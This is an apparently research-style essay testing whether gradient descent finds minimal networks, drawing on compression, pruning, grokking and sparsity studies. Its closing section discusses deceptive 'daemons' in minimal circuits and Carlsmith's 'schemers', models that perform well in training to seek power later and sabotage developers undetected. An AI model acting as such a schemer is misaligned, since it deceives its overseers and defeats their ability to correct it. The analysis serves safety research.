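If gradient descent favored the smallest adequate network, it should remain at that network when it starts there. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, using small recurrent networks for the languages aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and matched brackets. The table gives the approximate description length of the weights in bits and, in parentheses, how far the test loss exceeds the theoretical optimum.

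| Language | Golden network | Trained, no penalty | Trained, L1 | Trained, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 274 (0.1%) | 5,524 (0.2%) | 5,854 (0.5%) | 5,610 (0.3%) |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 599 (0.0%) | 20,043 (0.1%) | 20,541 (0.9%) | 19,909 (2.1%) |
| Matched brackets | 148 (0.8%) | 4,876 (1.0%) | 5,138 (5.0%) | 4,874 (4.4%) |

In every case, training moved the weights away from their golden values, and the description length grew 20- to 35-fold. The architecture was fixed, so the networks gained no units or connections, and the growth came from the extra digits needed to write the weights. Moving a weight from 1 to 1.003 barely changes the network's behavior, but it turns a very short fraction into 1003/1000.

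These results show that gradient descent does not favor weights that are simple to write down, but not that it adds needless parts to a circuit. Without a penalty, the test loss barely changed, and rounding might have recovered the original weights, though Abudy and colleagues did not try it. The L1 and L2 penalties did considerable damage, especially on matched brackets, but the team tested them only at one rather high strength and with one random seed.

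### Making description length the goal

Gradient descent cannot minimize description length, because the number of bits jumps up and down as a weight changes and so has no usable gradient. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a large population of networks, randomly adds or removes units and connections or alters weights, and replaces the worst-scoring networks with the best. They ran it with different objectives on six languages and put a copy of the golden network in each starting population. The table gives description length in bits and the excess test loss.

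| Language | Golden network | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) | 430 (13.0%) |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 (0.0%) | 366 (0.1%) | 602 (3.2%) | 736 (0.6%) |
| One kind of bracket | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) | 353 (15.1%) |
| Two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) | 1,757 (12.5%) |
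| Nested sums | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) | 3,004 (7.0%) |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) | 2,625 (39.4%) |

When the objective was description length, the search kept the golden network's size on the three simplest languages and roughly halved it on the other three. The "no penalty" runs could have grown further without their size limit, which was about three times the size of the golden network. Because the architecture could change in this experiment, the longer descriptions under L1 and L2 can reflect extra units and connections as well as extra digits.

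The halving also shows that an exact solution can be far from minimal, even when it was built by someone who knows the rule. Abudy and colleagues had built the networks for nested sums and toy English by hand, and the search found versions less than half as long that raised test loss by at most 2%.

Starting with the golden network in the population made the search easier, but this isn't always necessary. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) started from random networks with no hidden units. With 400 training examples, their search found an adder that they proved correct for every input. The best of 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks, trained by gradient descent on the same examples, got 79.4% of the test answers right.

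However, each run of the search in the 2025 study used 252 processor cores for up to two days, while the gradient descent experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer. An objective that favors small networks exists, but nobody has yet made it practical for large networks.

### Students the same size as their teachers

Another way to know a small solution in advance is to generate the data with a small network. In a teacher-student experiment, researchers fix a teacher network and train a student network, starting from random weights, to reproduce the teacher's outputs. If the student has as many units as the teacher, a perfect solution exists.

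Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used teacher networks that add up the outputs of k ReLU units, each responding to a different input direction. They trained student networks of various sizes, 1,000 times per size. The table shows how often the student got stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere.

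| Units in teacher | Same size | One extra unit | Two or more extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | never | never |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | never |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | never |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | never |

The largest student had 20 units, so the last row covers at most two extra units. Within this range, students with two more units than the minimum succeeded every time. For an 18-unit teacher, that is 11% more units than necessary, a much smaller gap than those on AdderBoard or in the lottery-ticket experiments.

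In the six-unit students that got stuck, five units closely matched five of the teacher's units but also leaned slightly towards the teacher's sixth. The student's remaining unit pointed away from the direction it should have learned. Turning it around would first have increased the loss, so gradient descent left it there. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) sorts the local minima of similar networks into families by how many student units point the wrong way like this.

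The stuck students still performed well. Their losses averaged between 0.02 and 0.033, so they missed only about 1% to 2.5% of the variation in the teacher's output. Whether gradient descent "fails" at the minimal size therefore depends on how much loss is tolerable, as it does with pruning.

Safran and Shamir conjectured that enough extra units might remove the bad minima entirely. For a related kind of network with two-dimensional inputs, *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) proves that bad minima persist however large the student is, because a stuck unit can split into several units that share its direction and are stuck together. But the proof doesn't show how often training reaches one of these minima, and Safran and Shamir's runs suggest that extra units can make this rare.

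A student may also leave its spare units unused. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2026) studied restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that learn the probability distribution of their data. When the student was larger than necessary, only some of its hidden units came to resemble the teacher's, so its effective size was smaller than its allotted size.

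### How far toy tasks carry over

Networks trained on toy tasks can be much larger than the minimal size, but the size of this gap probably doesn't transfer to language models. The first two AdderBoard networks were 1,216 and 329 times as large as the current hand-built record because addition has a very short rule, whereas much of what a language model stores has no such rule. For a network full of arbitrary facts, the storage bound from the previous section limits the slack ratio in bits to about 8.

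The abilities that do follow rules, such as arithmetic or tracking brackets, might be much more compressible. But a general model also has to recognize when each rule applies and combine it with everything else, and none of these experiments measures how many parameters that takes. People found the tiny adders because they already understood addition, whereas nobody has a comparable description of how to write an essay or fix a program.

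The ratio also depends on how much effort goes into finding smaller networks. Dozens of people and agents spent months shrinking one adder, and the ratio for trained networks fell from 608 to about 6, measured against the same 10-parameter solution. No large language model has received nearly as much effort to shrink it, relative to its complexity, so the ratio for an ordinary model could be closer to that of the first attempts than the final ones, at least for its rule-like parts.

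Ganesan's system cut addition to five parameters in minutes, but within its training limits it could not make a language model six times smaller without a substantial loss in performance. The goal was to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, using at most 20 million. The best network had 19.1 million parameters and used each of four blocks of weights twice. It scored 1.272 bits per byte of web text, compared with 1.066 for GPT-2 (lower is better), closing only 24% of the gap between the starting design and GPT-2. Each attempt could train on only a billion tokens for half an hour, so a 20-million-parameter model might still match GPT-2 with more training.

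## Whether training itself reduces complexity

The experiments so far compare finished networks with smaller ones, but one can also follow a single network through training. While the loss is falling quickly, the network may use more of its capacity because it is learning more. If training minimizes size, the network's effective size should start to fall once the loss has levelled off, since fitting the data better no longer gains much. Testing this requires a measure of effective size that can change while the parameter count stays fixed.

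### Measuring complexity by volume

The local learning coefficient, λ, is one such measure. Take a trained network and consider every nearby setting of its weights whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε, the volume of this set is roughly

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. (A logarithmic factor sometimes appears too, but it matters less.) When λ is large, the volume shrinks quickly as the tolerance falls, so the weights need to be set precisely.

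For example, suppose a network has two weights, and moving them by w₁ and w₂ from their best values raises the loss by w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Now suppose the loss rises by w₁² instead, so that w₂ has no effect. If each weight has a limited range, the settings within ε form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller reduces the disc's area by a factor of 100, but the strip's area by a factor of only 10.

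λ is at its maximum, d/2, when all d weights matter independently, and redundancy lowers it. The duplicate tanh units in the first section behave like the strip because only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so one weight can rise while the other falls by the same amount.

λ also determines how coarsely the weights can be rounded:

1. Round each of the d weights to a grid with spacing h. Each cell of the grid has volume h^d.
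2. The cell around the trained weights should fit inside the set within tolerance, which requires roughly h^d ≤ ε^λ.
3. The coarsest usable spacing is therefore h = ε^(λ/d).
4. If each weight ranges over an interval of length 1, it has 1/h possible levels, which take log₂(1/h) bits.

Putting these together,

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

With ε = 1/1024, log₂(1/ε) is 10, so the disc needs 5 bits per weight. The strip needs 5 bits for w₁ and none for w₂, an average of 2.5 per weight. A network with 1,000 weights would need 5,000 bits if λ were 500 and 1,000 bits if λ were 100. The formula is approximate because the second step compares only volumes, and a long thin set can have enough volume without having room for a cell.

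Urdshals and colleagues, who derive this formula, also connect λ to description length. For a network and n examples encoded with its help, the total is about

n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 2.0 and a λ of 100, while a more complex one has a loss of 1.9 and a λ of 1,000. The simple solution has the shorter total description length up to about 104,000 examples, and the complex one does after that. So a learner that minimized total description length perfectly would still move to more complex solutions as it saw more data, provided they lowered the loss enough. For gradient descent, unlike idealized Bayesian learning, the evidence for this behavior is only experimental.

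### Pythia models during training

Urdshals and colleagues tested the link on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using copies saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each copy, they estimated λ, then rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. They call the number of levels at that point critical.

Overall, Pythia models became harder to compress as they trained. The estimated λ rose during training, smoothly in all but the three smallest models. The critical number of levels also rose, and its relationship with λ was close to linear over much of training (R² = 0.98). The relationship was looser for low-rank factorization, where the share of parameters a model had to keep mostly rose with λ but levelled off late in training for the largest model.

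The estimates of λ are useful mainly for comparing copies of one model. They are only in the hundreds, for models with up to billions of parameters. Taken literally at a tolerance of 0.5, they would mean that a few hundred bits could hold the whole 6.9-billion-parameter model. But the formula drops constants and holds only for very small tolerances, and the estimates may be far too low.

The estimation method is one reason for doubt. It moves the weights randomly for 100 or 200 steps while the loss and a spring-like penalty pull them back, then multiplies the average rise in loss by 30. An estimate of 100 therefore corresponds to an average rise of 3.3, well above the tolerance of 0.5. The weights may be moving through a much wider region than the one that matters for compression.

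The fit is also a less direct test than its R² suggests. The formula makes λ proportional to the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the straight line was fitted to the number of levels. Linear and logarithmic relationships can look alike over a narrow range. The fits also leave out some of the saved copies, and any two quantities that rise steadily through training will correlate. None of this affects the finding that later copies needed more levels, because that measurement doesn't use λ.

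*Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026), another study of Pythia, supports the same conclusion. It measures computation that several layers produce only in combination. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, this measure rose 1.8-fold for pairs of layers and 64-fold for groups of six between an early baseline and the end of pretraining. The number of layers was fixed, so the network came to use its depth more.

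### More data and harder rounding

If networks pack more information into their weights as they train, rounding the weights should do more damage in networks trained on more data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found this in a study based on 465 training runs. They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens, rounded the weights afterwards, and fitted the resulting rise in loss with

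rise in loss = C × (Dᵖ / N^q) × e^(−P/γ)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits per weight, and the other letters are positive constants. The exponents p and q came out similar, so the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. For small models trained on a lot of data and rounded to very few bits, further training eventually made the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the weights of longer-trained models hold more information, so disturbing them costs more.

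*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same trend but explains it differently. Early in training the weights fluctuate a lot, and the network has to work despite that. Late in training they barely move, so rounding pushes them outside the range of their recent values. If this explanation is right, a fully trained network could be more fragile without being more complex.

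Later work supports something close to the second explanation. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) followed six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. One model, SmolLM3, trained at a constant learning rate for about ten trillion tokens. The damage from rounding its weights rose quickly at the start, then stayed roughly level until the developers lowered the learning rate to finish training, when it jumped.

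They then trained their own 160-million-parameter model on between 10 and 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. The damage was similar in every run. They argue that the earlier studies had mostly measured the effect of the learning-rate schedule, although the damage grew slowly with data in a still smaller model. The curvature of the loss rose sharply as the learning rate fell. Under the second-order formula used for pruning scores, the same rounding error increases the loss more when the curvature is greater.

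A steeper valley also has less volume, even if λ is the same. If the loss in the two-weight example rises by 100w₁² + 100w₂², the disc's area is 100 times smaller, but λ is still 1. A test at a single tolerance therefore cannot distinguish a steeper valley from one with a higher λ. If Pythia's learning rate also fell between the copies that Urdshals and colleagues compared, as is usual, some of the drop in compressibility may have come from steeper valleys.

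Networks also acquire some of their tolerance of rounding through training. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that rounding errors build up quickly from layer to layer in networks with random weights, and much more slowly in trained ones. The amount of stored information therefore can't be the only factor, because a random network holds no information about the data and should otherwise tolerate rounding best.

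So the evidence that more data by itself makes networks harder to round is weaker than it looked in 2024. But if training minimized size, compressibility should improve late in training, and these studies don't show that. In SmolLM3, compressibility held steady for trillions of tokens and then got worse.

### Networks that memorize first

Complexity does fall in some small networks. A network trained on part of an arithmetic table may soon answer every training example correctly while failing on the rest of the table. After many more steps, it can suddenly start to answer the rest correctly, which researchers call grokking. This is a better test of whether training itself reduces complexity than language modelling is. The training loss is already close to zero when the change happens, so little of the change can be due to learning more of the training data.

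*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of grokking, which assumes training with weight decay. Even after the network gets every training answer right, it can lower its prediction loss by raising the right answer's score, which makes it more confident. Higher scores need larger weights, but weight decay shrinks the weights. If two circuits both give the right answers, Varma and colleagues call the one that produces higher scores for the same weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) more efficient. Gradient descent gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other.

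As with stored facts, the norm needed to memorize examples grows with their number, while the norm needed to compute the rule does not. The rule is therefore more efficient above some critical number of examples. Networks memorize first because they learn to memorize faster than they learn the rule.

To check this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer Transformers to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. As the number of training examples grew, networks that could only memorize random labels needed a larger norm to produce the same scores, but networks that had learned the rule did not.

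The theory also predicted that the process could run backwards. Varma and colleagues took a network that had learned the rule perfectly and continued to train it on a small part of the same data. Below a certain number of examples, its accuracy on the rest fell to nearly zero, and that number was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as predicted. The network already had the rule and gave it up when memorizing became cheaper, which is good evidence that norm drives the change. (A size minimizer might do the same, since a table of a few answers can be smaller than a general rule.)

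However, a network with a low norm isn't necessarily small, as the duplicated tanh units and the golden networks show. Varma and colleagues also found that circuits for the same rule varied considerably in efficiency from run to run, and they suspect that the random starting weights determine which circuit training finds. If so, gradient descent reliably finds a circuit more efficient than memorizing, but not always the most efficient one for the rule.

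In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured how far they could compress these networks at each stage of training, to see whether the networks also became simpler. They replaced weight matrices with low-rank versions where that saved space, rounded the entries, and ran the result through bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program. They then searched for the settings that gave the smallest file while changing the loss by less than 1. On four arithmetic tasks, the file grew as the network memorized the training data, then shrank as it generalized.

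This is the clearest case of training reducing complexity, but the training setup directly encouraged some of the reduction. The main results come from networks trained with weight decay, random noise added to the weights, and a penalty on the effective rank of each matrix. Effective rank measures how evenly a matrix's singular values are spread. It is 2 for a 2 × 2 matrix with two equal singular values, and about 1.9 for the earlier example with values of 4 and 2. Penalizing effective rank therefore favors the same low-rank structure that the compression method exploits.

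Networks trained with weight decay alone also generalized, but they ended up more complex. A cruder version of the measure, using only rounding and file compression, did not show the fall in these networks' complexity for addition and subtraction. Small weights can still need many digits, as in the formal-language experiments.

In these experiments, networks trained without regularization stayed complex and never generalized. Plain gradient descent showed no visible tendency to simplify them once training loss was near zero. Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it takes longer and is often much harder to produce. Varma and colleagues take this as a sign that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay, but weaker.

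The fall in complexity also stopped well short of any proven minimum. DeMoss and colleagues used their complexity estimates to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on each network's error on new data, but none of the networks was simple enough for the limit to be informative. They attributed this to the small datasets and to the networks being far larger than the tasks needed.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. They usually train with weight decay, but on more text than they can memorize, so their training loss doesn't approach zero and they may never reach the stage at which weight decay dominates. Varma and colleagues expect realistic networks to contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. If so, general rules could replace memorized cases throughout training while total complexity still grows, and a single complexity measure for the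 whole network would not show this replacement.

*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes most of language-model pretraining as a slow compression that follows a short phase of fitting the data. Compression here means that the model's internal values carry less information about the input. This doesn't contradict the results for Pythia, because a network can discard more of its input while using more of its weights to determine what to discard.

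### Training with most weights at zero

Another approach is to force a network to be sparse throughout training and see what changes. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code, aiming to make the models easier to understand. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The fraction they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. This hard limit on the number of nonzero weights is stricter than adding a penalty to the loss.

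They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with a loss of at most 0.15. They fixed as many internal values as possible at their averages, then counted the nonzero weights connecting the rest.

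On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

The factor of 16 probably overstates how much more computation the dense model does. The search removes whole internal values but not individual weights. In a dense model, nearly every weight between two remaining values is nonzero, so it counts towards the circuit even if it has almost no effect. Since pruning can often delete half of a dense model's weights with little harm, a search that also removed weights would narrow the gap.

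Sparse and dense models may also use similar methods. One sparse model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they too rely on something like an average, spread over more weights.

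Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. With the total number of weight positions held fixed, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but raised its pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant reduced both circuit size and loss, but it increases the model's size in bits because the position of each nonzero weight must be recorded. When one weight in a thousand is nonzero, this takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues have not yet scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand.

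Training on more data lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits for these fixed tasks larger, even though the limit on nonzero weights still applied. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing whether longer training makes networks easier to prune.

The dense models reached the same pretraining loss without forming such small circuits, so ordinary training does not seem to minimize the number of weights behind each behaviour. It is less clear whether it wastes weights overall, because a dense model may use each weight for many tasks at once, making every task's circuit large while the whole network is fairly compact. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives this idea some support. Many of the nonzero weights in sparse models have a role that can be described on its own, unlike the weights in a dense Pythia model.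 Gao and colleagues mention the related hypothesis that a dense network approximates a much larger sparse one. If that is right, ordinary training favours fitting as much as possible into the available weights, and keeping each circuit small requires a separate constraint.

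## What the gap implies for treating gradient descent as a size minimizer

Many trained networks are larger than they need to be, and ordinary training does not reliably simplify them. This counts against some versions of the idea that gradient descent searches for small circuits, but not others.

### Training as a search for small circuits

The best-known version of this view comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In his MIT lecture, *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, he argued that the shortest program that does well on some data would also give the best predictions on new data, because it would have captured every regularity. But nobody knows how to find that program, since a small change to a program can completely change what it does. Circuits are easier to search, and Sutskever argued that backpropagation, the method that computes the slopes for gradient descent, can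 find "the best small circuit" for a problem. He said the rest of AI depends on this fact, but acknowledged that it is easy to construct data sets on which the search fails.

"The best small circuit" could mean the smallest circuit that solves the problem or the best circuit of a size fixed in advance. The lecture describes the second. Each training example is an equation, f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ, and training adjusts the weights θ until the equations roughly hold, without changing the network's size. A trained network could be far larger than necessary without contradicting this description. Sutskever later changed his wording to describe a large circuit whose weights contain little information, which is a claim about effective size.

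In a 2023 talk, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, he returned to programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data, K(X), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For any compression program C,

K(X) ≤ length of X after compression by C + length of C + a constant

because C's code and the compressed file together make up one program that outputs X. No computer can calculate K(X) in general. Sutskever's suggestion is that training a large network is a feasible substitute. The weights act as a program for a computer with limited memory and a limited number of steps, and gradient descent searches over such programs, which makes the network a "miniature Kolmogorov compressor".

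Here the network compresses the data, which does not require the network itself to be small. As with total description length in the last section, a more complex solution that lowers the loss is favored once there is enough data. Over Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, lowering the loss by 0.01 bits per token would save 150 billion bits, more than the 128 billion bits needed to store another 8 billion 16-bit weights.

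*Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, an informal dialogue between researchers, proposes a reason why training might favour simple solutions. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and counts shorter ones more heavily. Suppose that all programs are 100 bits long, and that one rule needs 20 bits and another needs 30. The remaining bits can take any value, so 2⁸⁰ programs carry out the shorter rule and 2⁷⁰ the longer one. A program picked at random is therefore 1,024 times as likely to carry out the shorter rule. One participant suggested that weights behave similarly, since a simple function leaves more of them free to vary, but warned that this account was heavily simplified, and the others disputed much of it.

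Some researchers go further and describe deep learning as program synthesis, meaning a search for simple programs built from reusable parts. Their best evidence is a few networks whose algorithms people have worked out from the weights. These cases show that training can find compact algorithms, but not how often it does or how close those algorithms are to minimal size.

### Small and fast circuits in arguments about deception

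Alignment researchers became interested in minimal circuits for a different reason. In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a process with its own goals that predicts well only because doing so serves those goals, and that might stop predicting well once this no longer serves them. These circuits are made of logic gates that each run once, so a circuit's size also measures how much computation it does. A short program, however, can repeat its steps for a very long time. Christiano was fairly convinced that searching for short programs with no limit on running time would produce daemons.

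His intuition was that a minimal circuit would not be a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well. If we replace that reasoning with the answer "yes", the circuit gets smaller and can never decide otherwise. This is hard to prove, because the daemon's reasoning may be entangled with the useful computation. In the extreme case, the daemon is cryptographically obfuscated, and no efficient procedure can turn it into the smaller circuit, even if one exists. Similarly, when pruning fails to shrink a trained network, a smaller equivalent network may still exist.

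Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that minimal circuits may be deceptive after all. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take a set of tasks such as "classify this image, given these training examples". For a large enough set, the smallest circuit may have to contain a learning algorithm, because storing a separate solution to every task would take more gates.
2. Suppose that on one of these tasks, the learning algorithm finds a model that behaves deceptively.
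3. Combine all the tasks into one. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same circuit, so it too produces deceptive behaviour on some inputs.

On this account, the weak point of a size penalty is that it applies to the outer circuit but not to whatever that circuit finds, and a fast search can find a model that runs slowly.

Commenters objected to the first two steps. One doubted that a minimal circuit would learn anything at run time, since a circuit with good heuristics built in should be faster than one that searches for them. Hubinger replied that for some sets of tasks, such as finding the minimum of any convex (bowl-shaped) function, a method like gradient descent seems hard to beat. Another commenter noted that the proof doesn't depend on what deception is, so it would work equally well for any other property. The argument therefore moves the question from one task to a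 set of tasks, where the presence of deception is still an assumption.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) applied similar reasoning to trained models. Carlsmith's term "schemer" here means a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

A model that does well in training only to further some other plan has to do more reasoning than one that simply aims to do the task. It must work out that doing well in training serves its plan, and keep checking whether it is time to act. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it must avoid getting caught.

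Carlsmith roughly estimated how much speed a schemer loses and how many parameters it might save. Suppose a model can take up to 10,000 sequential steps for each input, and a schemer uses ten of them to decide to play along. That overhead is 0.1% of the computation. But a schemer might save parameters by having a simpler goal. If a trillion-parameter model devotes 1% of its capacity to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, so leaving one out saves at most 0.0001%. The saving is probably even smaller, because a schemer also needs to understand honesty to fake it. Carlsmith concluded that the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity, but that both could easily be too small to matter.

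### Three separate claims

These arguments lean on different claims about training:

- Near-minimality: the trained network is close to the smallest that performs as well.
- Preference: among equally good solutions, training favours smaller ones.
- Removal: training strips out parts that the network does not need.

Christiano's question is about exact minima, so a reassuring answer would apply to real networks only if they were close to minimal size. The volume argument supports only a preference for smaller solutions. Carlsmith's speed argument requires that training either favor less computation or put enough pressure on performance to remove a 0.1% overhead.

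Near-minimality is the easiest claim to test, because a single smaller network that performs equally well counts against it. The small adders and the pruned image classifiers refute it, with size ratios of ten or more. For language models, the ratio under a strict tolerance is smaller, about 2.5 for models trained to be sparse. A model full of facts can't have a very large ratio in bits, because a smaller model would still need enough storage for those facts.

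Even these modest ratios are far too large for an argument from minimal size to work. Let m be the size of the smallest network that does the task honestly, and suppose scheming adds a fraction δ to it. Knowing that a trained network is close to minimal rules out a schemer only if

slack ratio < 1 + δ

With an overhead of 0.1%, the ratio would have to be below 1.001. No compression experiment comes close to showing this, and many show that the ratio is higher.

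### Why slack does not refute a preference

A learner can strongly favour small circuits and still end up with a large one, because there are far more large ones. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the literature.

Take a circuit of s gates that solves a task, and add one idle gate, which reads two existing signals and whose output goes nowhere. The new gate can take each input from about s places, so there are about s² ways to add it, and all of them leave the circuit's behaviour unchanged. Now suppose that a learner picks among working circuits at random, but that every extra gate makes a circuit less likely by a factor of 2^β. The larger circuits as a group then have

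s² × 2^(−β)

times the probability of the original. The original is the more likely outcome only if β exceeds 2 log₂(s), which is about 20 bits for a circuit of 1,000 gates.

| Penalty per gate | One particular circuit with an idle gate | All circuits with one idle gate together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,000 times less likely than the original | 1,000 times more likely |
| 20 bits | 1 million times less likely | about equally likely |
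| 30 bits | 1 billion times less likely | 1,000 times less likely |

With a penalty of 10 bits per gate, the learner favours a circuit a thousandfold over one with an extra gate, yet it nearly always ends up with idle gates because there are so many more circuits that contain them. Specifying which two signals feed a gate takes roughly 20 bits, so a penalty equal to the length of the circuit's description would only just balance the number of wasteful alternatives.

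The same logic applies to trained networks, although the numbers do not, because a trained network is not a random draw from a list of circuits. The volume argument even depends on this logic. In the earlier example, the 20-bit rule was likelier because 80 bits of each program were padding. If training favours simple functions for this reason, we should expect to find them in networks with plenty of unused capacity.

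To test whether gradient descent favors small solutions, we would need to compare solutions of different sizes that perform equally well in the same architecture, and count how often training reaches each kind. The grokking experiments come closest, but in them the switches between memorizing and using the rule followed weight norm, so they are more direct evidence that training favors low norm than that it favors small size. The exact networks for formal languages are evidence against a preference for short descriptions, because training moved away from them even when it started there. Neither result measures how many gates or connections a trained network would have if norm and precision were held equal.

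### Whether training removes what is idle

The removal claim has a clearer answer, at least for plain gradient descent. Consider one tanh unit from the network in the first section, which contributes a × tanh(bx + c) to the output. If e(x) is the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output on input x, then

slope for a = average of e(x) × tanh(bx + c)

slope for b = average of e(x) × a × x × (1 − tanh²(bx + c))

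An idle unit has a = 0, so the slopes for b and c are both zero. The slope for a is zero only if the unit's activity has no relation to the remaining error. Otherwise the next step gives the unit some influence on the output. Gradient descent therefore either leaves an idle unit alone or puts it to use, and nothing in these formulas favors having fewer units. Two units with identical weights also receive identical updates, so they remain duplicates.

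Removal therefore needs some additional pressure. Weight decay can supply some, and the grokking networks of DeMoss and colleagues became simpler only with regularization. Language models mostly became harder to compress as they trained, which is not what we would expect from steady removal. But new learning could hide some removal, because training might remove old parts of a network while adding others.

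How far a finished network can be compressed is weak evidence about whether gradient descent removes unused capacity. A network that still has idle capacity may have had much more of it earlier in training, and a network with none may have put all its capacity to use without any being removed.

### What training might favour instead

If training does not minimize size, something else has to explain why networks so often find solutions that work on new data. One candidate is low weight norm. Gradient descent can favour it even without weight decay, as the two-weight loss used earlier to explain pruning shows:

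loss = (w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

Training from (0, 0) gives both weights the same update at every step and ends at (1, 1). The sum of squares is then 2, the lowest possible for a perfect solution. The solutions with the fewest nonzero weights are (2, 0) and (0, 2), each with a sum of squares of 4, and training from zero never reaches them. Training from (0.5, 0) ends at (1.25, 0.75), so the outcome also depends on the starting point.

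A second account appeals to parameter volume. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2020 that gradient descent behaves much like random sampling, so that the chance of learning a function is close to the chance that random weights compute it, given that they fit the training data. Carlsmith discusses a theoretical result that Mingard connects with this. It says roughly that random weights compute a function f with probability

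P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant that does not depend on f. Carlsmith suspects that the bound is nearly empty. For any way of assigning probabilities, one can design a code that gives likely functions short names, which makes them "simple" by construction. The bound also only limits how likely complex functions can be, and does not say that every simple function is likely.

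Experiments avoid the circularity by measuring simplicity separately. One that Carlsmith cites used a small network that maps several yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output. Its complexity measure was based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns in the list of outputs. With random weights, the network computed simple functions more often than complex ones. This is evidence of a preference for simple functions, but not for small circuits, because a large circuit can also compute a simple function.

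The third account concerns which solutions training can reach step by step. In the dialogue on Solomonoff induction, one participant argues that training tends to find efficient changes to a network's current solution, rather than the most efficient solution overall. The standard example is parity. Suppose a network receives 50 random bits and must output whether an odd number of ten particular bits are ones, without being told which ten. Nine two-input gates are enough to compute the answer, and linear algebra can identify the right bits from about 60 examples. But computing parity from a set that includes only nine of the right ten bits gives the correct answer exactly half the time, which is no better than chance, so gradient descent gets almost no signal that it is close to the solution.

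Parity shows that gradient descent can fail to find a very small solution even when one exists, and the lottery-ticket and teacher-student experiments also suggest this. The same participant thinks the solutions it does find are often more modular than the optimal ones, because training can build them from parts that are each useful on their own.

These accounts can all be partly true, but none predicts networks of minimal size. Low norm can favour splitting one unit into two, large volume leaves many weights free to vary, and extra units give training more ways to reach a solution. Finding that trained networks are larger than necessary therefore does not help much in choosing between the accounts.

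### When redundancy is useful

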